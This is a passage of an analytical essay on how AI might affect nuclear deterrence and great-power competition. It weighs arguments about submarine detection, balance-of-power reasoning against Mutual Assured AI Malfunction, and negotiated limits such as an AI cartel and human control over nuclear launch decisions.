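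Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in the same collection as Mueller. No computer, however intelligent, can predict which route a general will take if he chooses it by tossing a coin in private, and a navy worried that its missile submarines could be detected in the ocean could put them in Lake Superior. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. His evidence is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy but can deter an invasion. American superiority has not persuaded it to give up its nuclear weapons.

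These arguments are strongest if states have time to respond. Winter-Levy compares the speed at which AI creates a new military advantage with the speed at which other states adapt. If the advantage develops faster than they can adapt, a "window of vulnerability" opens. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Rivals would notice if the United States put millions of new sensors in the ocean, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how it analysed data it already collected, which is the kind of improvement AI is best suited to provide.

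Strategists also disagree about how much success an attacker needs. The usual academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long sought to limit the damage from retaliation, and for that purpose losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI that left an attacker well short of a disarming strike could therefore still affect which weapons governments build and what threats they make.

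Defensive measures also bring dangers. Missile trucks have more accidents when they move fast, and a government that fears for its communications may let junior commanders fire without further orders. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in risky ways in their nuclear systems. A government that fears losing its missiles has more reason to automate its warning system. Engineers would have to train that system on simulated attacks, however, because there are hardly any real ones. If AI made submarines seem easier to find, governments might automate more out of fear, even if the submarines were still safe.

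The article also gives reasons for calm. Military leaders want equipment that works, test it, and dislike handing over decisions about nuclear war. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association considers this principle necessary but insufficient. A human could still choose from a short list of options that an algorithm had drawn up, with too little time to think of others.

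If Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Fearon are right, Hendrycks and colleagues overstate what the winner of an AI race could do to a nuclear power. A rival should then expect less harm from a superintelligence that its enemy controls, and would have less reason to resort to sabotage. A very fast advance in AI would weaken this conclusion, and Lalwani thinks governments should plan for one even if they consider it unlikely.

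### What balance-of-power reasoning would recommend

Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage a rival's project unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja later described such a threat as an effort to "maintain some balance of power". Balance-of-power reasoning can support the threat but does not require it, because the reasoning starts from the size of the gap between states, and sabotage is only one way of keeping that gap small.

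| Approach | What it tries to control | Advice to the state that is behind | Advice to the state that is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | The gap in capability | Catch up, copy the leader or find allies | Avoid a lead that unites the others against you |
| Deterrence | The decision to make a bid | Threaten to disable the project | Stay short of the line, or prepare for sabotage |
| Negotiated limits | Specified activities | Offer restraint in return for restraint | Accept limits and inspection |

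Suppose American AI capability is 100 and Chinese capability is 90. If American capability rises to 150, a Chinese government that thinks in terms of balance will try to reach about 140 by spending more, stealing designs or pooling resources with other countries. A government relying on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) might accept a gap of 60 as long as the Americans had not automated their research. If the two countries had agreed on a limit of 120, the Americans would have broken it, regardless of China's capability.

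Allies would matter less in AI competition than they did in Renaissance Italy. When Milan changed sides, its troops went with it, but a country with no leading AI company has little AI capability to bring to a new ally. It may have chips, electricity, money or engineers, but these take longer to turn into capability. Most balancing would therefore be what Waltz called internal balancing, in which each state builds up its own strength.

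An associational balance, in which the powers agree on a distribution of power that protects them all, would require harder steps from the leader. Mueller mentions technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, and a multinational project whose other members might restrain the United States. Such measures could reassure a rival that feared domination, but they would also increase its capabilities, including its ability to attack.

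*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a wider "Multipolar Strategy" that combines MAIM with restrictions on the spread of AI capabilities, such as advanced chips, and with efforts to keep the country competitive. These aims partly conflict. Keeping chips from terrorists is compatible with a balance between the great powers, but keeping them from China would widen the capability gap that China fears.

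In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes the fewest precautions when its rival is close behind. Two states with equal capability may therefore be safe from domination by each other but in greater danger from an accident. Scales show only the difference in weight between the two pans, so someone who reasons from the metaphor of a balance could be content while both sides became more dangerous at the same pace.

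Negotiated limits can address that danger directly by restricting what both sides do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the costs of a race can exceed the benefits of winning. A government that judges the costs to be that high has reason to accept a limit, but it needs to know that its rival is complying.

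Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control will fail this test. Military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors looking closely enough to catch a violation would also learn military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that outsiders could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. The cartel could make military AI easier to count, but it would do less about a civilian laboratory close to superintelligence, which is the case MAIM was designed for.

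Limiting AI in nuclear command is a smaller task because few governments and systems are involved. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make a formal and preferably binding commitment to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes holding technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation, and ending plans that depend on prompt retaliation. Ending those plans would give leaders more time to question a machine's output, but they would agree to it only if they trusted their weapons to survive an attack in the meantime.
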